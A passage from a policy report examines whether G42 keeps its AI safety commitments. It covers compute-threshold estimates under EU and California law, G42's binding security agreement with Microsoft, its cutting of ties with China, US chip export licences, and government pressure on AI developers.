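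*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes OpenAI's preparations just before enforcement began. OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its regulatory obligations. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, a wider range than G42's two thresholds. Developers that want to do the same can use METR's template, the *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53.

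G42's known models are too small to trigger either set of safety duties. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from). The figures below use the sizes in the two Jais reports. For Jais 3, they cover the training of the underlying K2 Horizon models but not the later Arabic training.

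| Model | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | 9% | 1% |
| Jais 3, 375 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 24% | 2% |
| Jais 3, 32 billion parameters | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 46% | 5% |

The 32-billion model took more computing than the 375-billion one because the larger model uses only about 24 billion of its parameters at a time. The total would reach the EU's threshold only if the Arabic training had more than doubled it, which is very unlikely. A larger model that G42 has not disclosed could change the answer. California's law could then apply to that model if G42 offered it in California, even though the company is based in Abu Dhabi.

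Some EU rules probably do apply. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU that make their models available inside it. The Commission generally counts a text model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and all three models in the table exceed that. But open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most duties, and their providers mainly need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It is also unclear which partner would be responsible for joint projects such as Jais.

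Outsiders therefore still have only G42's word that it follows its safety framework. The same is probably true of smaller private signatories such as Cohere, Naver and Magic. Even Britain, which announced the Seoul commitments, lacks the powers to check whether companies keep them. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of legal access to models among the gaps in British regulation.

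### Governments that pressed private signatories

Private signatories also face state pressure, most clearly in the dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the department, but refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to force it to cooperate under a law meant for emergencies.

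Anthropic refused and lost the contract. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department carried out its threat to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California suspended the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work within hours of the deadline and said the agreement contained similar limits.

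The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, which the Seoul commitments barely cover. Anthropic published its new safety policy on 24 February, the day Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei. There is no evidence that the government asked for that policy or that the two events were connected. But the dispute does show that a government can put pressure on a private developer it doesn't own by threatening the company's other customers and suppliers, as well as its government contracts.

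In June 2026, within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security. The government was more cautious in this case than Anthropic, which had judged its safeguards good enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. But the administration also kept new models from British testers for a time, so it has both tightened and loosened checks on AI models.

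Other governments pressed for stronger safeguards in January 2026, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images spread. xAI then restricted the image feature. The governments were engaged in ordinary regulation of a present harm, which had little to do with the severe risks in the pledge.

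A private signatory can at least resist in public. Anthropic explained its refusal, went to court and won an initial ruling. G42's executives would have no obvious court to turn to if Sheikh Tahnoon told them to drop a safeguard.

But resisting did not give Anthropic control over how its model was used. Amodei later conceded that he did not know how the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike on Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. A developer that cannot see how a government uses its model has to take the government's word that it is respecting the developer's limits.

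## G42's security promises to Microsoft and the United States

G42 needs advanced American chips, and the US government decides who can buy them. To get them, G42 has made security promises to Microsoft and the US government. Unlike the Seoul pledge, these promises carry penalties. G42 seems to have done much of what it promised. But some of the terms are secret, and the known ones are mostly meant to keep American technology away from China rather than to protect the public from dangerous models.

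### The agreement with Microsoft

Microsoft's April 2024 investment in G42 came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft (2024) described as binding and the first of its kind. Despite its name, only the two companies are parties to it. Each owes security assurances to its own government, and they consulted both governments on the text. The US and the UAE had no agreement of their own on transferring sensitive technology, according to *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today.

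The contract is not public, but Microsoft executives described parts of it to Reuters. G42 has to check who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. In November 2025, Microsoft said the contract covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks.

"Responsible AI" is the most likely of these promises to cover severe misuse of a model. Microsoft has its own safety framework and could have asked G42 to test whether its models help with biological weapons, but the phrase could also mean little more than fairness and transparency. Customer checks might prevent some misuse too, by letting a company turn away suspicious customers.

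If G42 breaks its security promises, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize G42's assets in many countries. Without arbitration, Microsoft would have to rely on the UAE's courts in a dispute with a company that Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler chairs.

Still, Microsoft would hurt its own business by punishing G42, because it owns part of the company and sells it cloud services. Microsoft says it has built a strong compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards, but no audit results are publicly known. In 2024 the US government was probably the stronger check on G42, because the second phase of the deal, which could include chips and model weights, needed the Commerce Department's approval.

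### Cutting ties with China

G42 used to buy servers and other equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company blacklisted by the US, and held stakes in Chinese companies including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The New York Times reported on these ties in November 2023. Weeks later, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, according to Fortune (2023). The Microsoft deal also carried a political condition that G42 stop using Huawei equipment, according to a Reuters column in The Financial Express.

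By February 2024, Xiao had told Bloomberg that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, took them over. EnterpriseAM reports that Lunate, an investment manager, took over a $10 billion technology fund based in Shanghai that a G42 subsidiary had run. G42 could truthfully say that it no longer owned the stakes, but if the US wanted to end the Chinese interests of the people who control G42, the transfer did little to achieve that.

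G42's removal of its Huawei hardware is harder to verify. According to Asia Financial, the task was lengthy and G42 had only begun it in early 2024. Nobody has published an inventory showing that the last Huawei server is gone. Microsoft may know more, since G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud. In *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024), the presidential technology adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomes the deal because it pushed Huawei out.

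In July 2024 the Republican chairmen of two House committees told the White House in a letter that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to entities linked to China, including some working to evade US sanctions. The letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), gives no details of those ties. The chairmen asked for an intelligence assessment before any technology, services or research went to G42, and for much stronger safeguards for the second phase.

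Middle East Eye, citing the Financial Times, later reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped to extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. This would not have breached the Microsoft agreement, which came two years after that, but it helps to explain why American officials wanted more than G42's assurances.

### Permission to buy chips

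The US at first let Microsoft, but not G42, take advanced chips to the UAE. Axios reported that this approval was delayed because officials feared the technology would end up in China. The table shows how the permissions grew. Quantities are given in older Nvidia A100 chips for Microsoft's licences and in the far more powerful GB300 for G42's.

| Permission | Recipient | Amount | Known conditions |
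|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Cybersecurity and national security requirements |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Updated technology safeguards |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No stated limit | End-use rules, and an expiry date of 6 April 2027 |

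Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saw the September 2025 licence as a "first step" and suggested that G42 might eventually get its own, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). G42 received its own licence nine days after that article.

In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department made the November 2025 approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said its Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor compliance. The requirements are secret. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approval declined to describe them.

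G42 says it puts the chips in a Regulated Technology Environment, a secure part of its data centres that it developed with guidance from both governments. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the environment's controls include staff screening, restricted access, continuous logging and principles from an American cybersecurity standard. G42 also plans a system to verify where the chips are and continuously show who uses them and for what.

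Direct access to that information would give regulators a much better check than G42's annual transparency report, but the public descriptions do not say how much of it regulators see. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy is the Commerce Department's approved outside security consultant for a chip deployment at a Saudi university. The department's statement on G42 mentions no such consultant. Any assessment of G42 by Alvarez & Marsal would also need some discounting, because the consultancy's team helped design the Regulated Technology Environment while at another firm.

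The approval let the US punish a breach by stopping later deliveries. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 by July 2026, according to the national security site Just Security, and G42 had once hoped for 100,000 a year. Security was not the only reason for the wait. Just Security adds that the Commerce Department reportedly authorised sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges.

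### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the US stopped requiring G42 and Core42 to get a licence for each purchase of advanced chips, under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The exemption lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the two become US companies or the Commerce Department approves them again. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a law firm summary by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), gives the expiry date as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April.

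The text does not explain what becoming a US company would involve. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported days later that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. If G42 also moved its headquarters, its home government under the Seoul commitments would become the US government, instead of one run by its chairman's colleagues and relatives.

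The bureau still has an export control officer in the UAE, and rules on who may use the chips and for what purpose still apply. Every end user must also be on the approved list, so the UAE's government agencies, which are on it with no expiry date, could not simply buy chips for G42 to use if G42's exemption lapsed. However, officials have fewer occasions to question a company that no longer applies for each shipment.

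Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejects the criticism of the rule. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), the company argues that closer ties will make the technology safer. The argument has some merit, since a supplier has more influence over a customer it still supplies than over one that has turned to Huawei.

Critics suspect that Washington had other motives. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the rule also promises favourable treatment of chip applications involving MGX, the state-backed fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee argue that the administration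 has rewarded the UAE despite G42's past ties to companies associated with China's military.

Some of the criticism is probably partisan, since Republicans led it under Biden and Democrats under Trump. But in 2024, Pentagon officials reportedly doubted G42's break with China even though the administration they worked for supported the deal.

### How these promises differ from the Seoul pledge

| | Seoul pledge | Microsoft agreement | US chip permissions |
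|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to | The public | Microsoft, with assurances to both governments | The US Commerce Department |
| Subject | Severe risks from the developer's own models | Security, exports, data, responsible AI and customer checks | Theft, diversion and forbidden uses of American technology |
| Verification | Self-reporting | Microsoft, by unpublished methods | US officials, by partly secret methods |
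| Penalty | None | Fines, arbitration and seizure of assets | Loss of chips, and penalties under US export law |

G42's security promises are stronger on the last two points, but they cover a much narrower subject. A customer could, for example, rent time on G42's American chips and train an openly available model to design more dangerous viruses. G42's checks might catch this customer fairly easily if it had a hidden Chinese owner, but would be less likely to if it had no suspicious connections. American rules restrict exports for biological weapons, but they depend on what is known about the user's purpose and don't require tests of what a model can do. G42's safety framework calls for such tests only on G42's models, so it wouldn't cover this one.

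Both sets of promises address theft, because the Seoul commitments also mention strong security for unreleased weights. Staff screening and access controls help G42 meet both. But G42 releases its Jais models openly, so the secure environment mostly protects other companies' technology. For instance, G42 is building a very large computing cluster in the UAE for OpenAI (G42, 2025).

In 2024 American officials were already warning that AI could make it easier to engineer chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the House chairmen had raised G42's work on biotechnology and surveillance with Microsoft. None of the published conditions requires G42 to test whether its own models could help engineer such weapons, though a secret one might.

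### Did American leverage make G42 keep its promises?

G42's conduct gives some support to the claim that state-linked companies keep promises when another state controls something they need. G42 gave up Chinese suppliers, sold its Chinese stakes, accepted arbitration abroad and built a secure environment to American specifications, all while it wanted chips that it could get only with US permission. Its record is patchier on promises that no outsider enforces, such as the public leaderboard and the yearly audits. Since the company and its chairman were the same in both cases, state ties can't explain the difference.

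But G42 told Bloomberg that it had been aligning itself with American partners since 2022, before the pressure became public. If that is true, it may have wanted to leave China anyway. The promises were also easier to keep than they look if Sheikh Tahnoon's other fund could take over the Chinese stakes.

The growing number of permissions is weak evidence that G42 complied. The July 2026 rule justifies better treatment of the UAE partly by its export controls, but also by its help in the war with Iran and its investments in the US, which the government values at over $1 trillion. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador likewise presented the 2025 approval as the result of talks between the two governments. A government that wants an ally's help may overlook lapses by that ally's companies, and there is no public case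 of Microsoft or the US punishing G42 for one.

The evidence best supports the narrower claim that G42 takes expensive steps when the US asks for them and can check whether they happen. The US could use the same leverage for public safety, for example by renewing the chip exemption in April 2027 only if G42 publishes its yearly audits. G42 would have a strong reason to agree. That leverage will shrink as more chips arrive, because G42 can keep using the ones it already has.
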